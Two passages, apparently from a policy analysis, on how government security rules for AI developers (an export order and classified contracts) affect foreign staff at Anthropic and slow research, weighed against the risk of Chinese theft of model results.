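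How many foreign staff a developer loses depends on which legal route the government uses. A classified contract excludes most non-citizens from the classified project, while an export order can cut them off from the company's main product overnight. The June order did not cover permanent residents, though they would ordinarily not qualify for the clearance that classified work requires. The government acknowledged part of the problem two weeks later, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials could have avoided much of the disruption by restricting only direct access to model weights and giving the company time to separate the people affected.

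Security rules would also slow research. Engineers would wait for clearances or licenses, and isolated networks would make it harder to test ideas and share code. If every American developer had to follow the same rules, none would fall behind a less careful American rival, which addresses part of the Institute for Progress's concern about competition, but the rules would not slow a Chinese developer. Supporters can answer that a faster American company gains little if China can copy its results, though this is persuasive only if the rules stop the theft. The size of the delay is uncertain, and Anthropic built its isolated prototype largely to measure it.
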